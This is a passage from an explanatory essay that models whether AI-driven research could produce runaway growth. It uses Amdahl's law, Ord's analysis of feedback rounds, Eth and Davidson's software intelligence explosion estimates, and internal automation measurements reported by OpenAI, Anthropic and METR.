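The limit is less strict if machines can make up for some of the missing human work. A researcher who can afford only one experiment has to choose it carefully. If machines can run fifty experiments cheaply, she can choose less carefully and look at the results. A more general formula allows for this:

speedup = [h + (1 − h)m^(−p)]^(−1/p)

Here p measures how poorly machine work replaces human work. Replacement gets easier as p approaches zero, and at p = 1 the formula is Amdahl's law. The table uses a human share of 10 percent.

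| Speed of the machines' part | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 28 | 63 |
| 1,000,000 times | 10 | 98 | 250,000 |
| Infinite | 10 | 100 | no limit |

In the last column, growth can run away even though people still contribute. If the machines' speed rises in proportion to the technology they improve, keeping people in a tenth of the work lowers the feedback exponent by only 0.1. With the exponent estimated for chips, the result would be 1.71 instead of 1.81. The speedup is still limited whenever p is above zero, but at p = 0.1 the limit is ten billion-fold, so growth would meet other obstacles first.

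Whether people and machines together could produce runaway growth therefore depends heavily on p. We can learn little about p from past data, because until recently machines could do only a small part of research. The value of p probably also differs between tasks. For example, running more experiments can partly replace good judgement about which ones to run, but it can't replace a person's legal approval of a drug.

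### How long one round takes

A process that waits for people can also be slow because each round takes time. Ord treats improvement as a series of separate rounds and works out under what conditions ability can become infinite in a finite time. Infinitely many rounds must fit into that time, and their combined gains must have no upper limit.

The first condition holds in Yudkowsky's 1998 example, where each round takes half as long as the one before. If the rounds instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, even though the length of a round shrinks towards zero. Larger gains per round can't make up for this. If every round takes at least a day, for example, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, and a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total.

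When generation time has a lower limit, Ord's result rules out growth to infinity in a finite time, but not runaway growth in which the rate keeps rising. For example, ability could grow by 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second and 40 percent in the third, even though every round takes a year. Ord concludes that this kind of growth is much easier to achieve than growth towards a vertical asymptote.

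The loops in AI research vary widely in length. According to Ord, improving the software around a model can take seconds, developing a better training method takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The fastest loops also tend to change the least. Ord doubts that a fixed model could keep improving for long by redesigning only the software around it. Such a model would be limited in much the same way as Engelbart's team, which could redesign its tools but not its members' brains.

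Ord thinks growth could plausibly start out exponential, at the pace of human research. It would speed up as machines shortened the rounds, become exponential again at a much higher rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. Even a tenfold speedup with no further acceleration would produce a decade of progress every year, which he considers dangerously fast.

### Loops that pass through people

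Ord's paper is about AI, but by inference his condition also limits loops in which people must become more capable before making the next improvement. Growing up and training take years, and that time can't shrink rapidly towards zero.

One example is embryo selection, in which parents who use in vitro fertilization would choose among their embryos using genetic predictions. Unlike schooling and tools, this would change the biology of the brain, so it partly answers Yudkowsky's objection. But the children would have to grow up before they could improve the method. Inventors typically start at about 29, so one round of improvement would take about 30 years.

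The table compares four loops, assuming for illustration that every round raises research ability by 20 percent. The times per round are also rough assumptions.

| Loop | Time per round | Rounds in 30 years | Total gain in 30 years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 30 years | 1 | 1.2 times | 0.6% |
| Better training of specialists | 10 years | 3 | 1.7 times | 1.8% |
| Brain implants | 5 years | 6 | 3 times | 3.7% |
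| New AI models | 6 months | 60 | 56,000 times | 44% |

Growth is exponential in every row, and the rates differ only because the rounds differ in length. A loop through embryo selection could accelerate if each generation gained more than the last, but ten rounds would take centuries. Selecting among several generations of cells in a laboratory might make each step larger, but it wouldn't shorten the feedback loop, because the resulting people would still have to grow up before they could do research.

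Brain implants would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, but surgeons would still have to test each design, and patients would have to recover and learn to use it. Greater intelligence may be unable to shorten some of that time. Anthropic makes the same point about drugs, since learning the effects of decades of use takes decades. Engineers could update an implant's software much more often, but then the biological brain would be the fixed part of the loop, and Amdahl's law would apply again.

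### Whether AI software could improve itself fast enough

A loop made only of software could avoid waiting for people or new chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assuming that AI can already do all AI research and that the amount of hardware stays fixed. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Progress speeds up if each doubling of research effort leads to more than one doubling of efficiency.

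To estimate this ratio, they compared the past growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. They measured efficiency growth by how quickly the computing power needed for a given level of performance had fallen. One estimate for language models found that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance halved about every 3.6 months, though part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for software efficiency.

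Eth and Davidson concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which implies acceleration. In that case, the first AI systems able to automate AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months. Eth and Davidson describe the estimates as uncertain, and different values could reverse the conclusion. If the number of researchers doubled every 10 months, for example, efficiency doubling every 6 months would give a ratio of 1.7, but doubling every 14 months would give 0.7, which is below the threshold for acceleration.

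Rates of improvement also differ widely between fields. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition and every 4 months for the game of Go. Among algorithms in general, nearly half of the types barely improved on very large problems over several decades. If AI research moved to a new kind of system, its software might not improve as fast as language models have.

Ord points out that models of this kind predict an explosion of labour, with AI doing more and more work at a given level of ability, rather than an explosion of intelligence. He thinks they may understate what would happen, because AI could also use that labour to become more intelligent. But more computing may not help much with work whose quality no program can check.

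### Computing power as the bottleneck

The main objection is that AI systems doing research need computers for their experiments as well as for running themselves. The computing power available to human researchers grew along with their number. If the extra computing power caused much of the progress, Eth and Davidson's method credits researchers with too much of it.

A made-up example shows how much this could change the result. Suppose software efficiency quadruples every year, computing power for experiments also quadruples, and the number of researchers grows by 50 percent. The table shows how many further doublings follow from one doubling of efficiency under three assumptions, all with fixed hardware. Progress speeds up if that number is above 1.

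| Assumption | Further doublings |
|---|---|
| Only the amount of research labour matters | 3.4 |
| Labour and experiments matter equally, and the number of experiments stays fixed | 0.8 |
| Labour and experiments matter equally, and better software makes experiments cheaper | 1.5 |

The data are the same in all three rows, but progress accelerates only in the first and third. The third assumption is close to Forethought's answer. Forethought observes that algorithmic improvements have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so doubling efficiency allows twice as many experiments on the same chips.

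Whether that answer works depends on how large the models used in experiments must be. If researchers can learn what they need from small models of a fixed size, better software lets them run more and more tests. If they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest ones, a company that uses its efficiency gains to train larger models won't be able to run many more tests, and the second assumption would be closer to the truth.

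Training time is a separate obstacle, since a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson think better algorithms could shorten each successive training run, so progress could keep speeding up. Ord expects training time to eventually reach a minimum, which would turn the acceleration into fast exponential growth.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes a survey that asked OpenAI's researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff, so they would apparently rather lose a given percentage of colleagues than of computing power. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that computing power is already at least as scarce as labour.

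### How fast the human share is falling

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tries to track automation inside the company directly. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 agents working without human help completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent.

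The share of the shorter tasks that still needed people therefore fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months. If it kept falling at that proportional rate, it would reach 10 percent in about 33 months, or the middle of 2029. This is arithmetic, not a forecast. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand to agents, so the figures don't isolate a change in ability. They also leave out work that researchers never delegate, and they measure success on a set of tasks rather than the share of research time that people no longer have to spend.

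Progress was uneven too. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. As the easier parts are automated, the harder ones take up more of the remaining human time and increasingly determine how fast the work gets done.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, but Anthropic believes the true increase was somewhat lower.

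People still had a clearer advantage in judgement. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of April 2026 beat the human choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. This suggests that good researchers still had a large lead in such decisions in the spring of 2026.

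Whether AI research as a whole has sped up matters more for runaway growth than how many tasks AI completes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this using internal company data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on a broad set of tests rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

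METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but stressed that it had no decisive evidence. On that guess, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.7. Under Amdahl's law, we would expect that speedup if nearly 60 percent of the process still ran at its old speed and the rest took no time. The slow part would include waiting for computers as well as for people, which may be why AI can write most of the code without speeding up progress nearly as much.

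METR cautions that the speedup it measured may not extend to less clearly defined work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because a program can check the answers.

A single rise in pace could be a level effect or the start of runaway growth. To tell them apart, METR would have to repeat its measurement and check whether the pace had risen again because of AI's contributions in the meantime. In October 2026, METR found that AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact model-training task independently.
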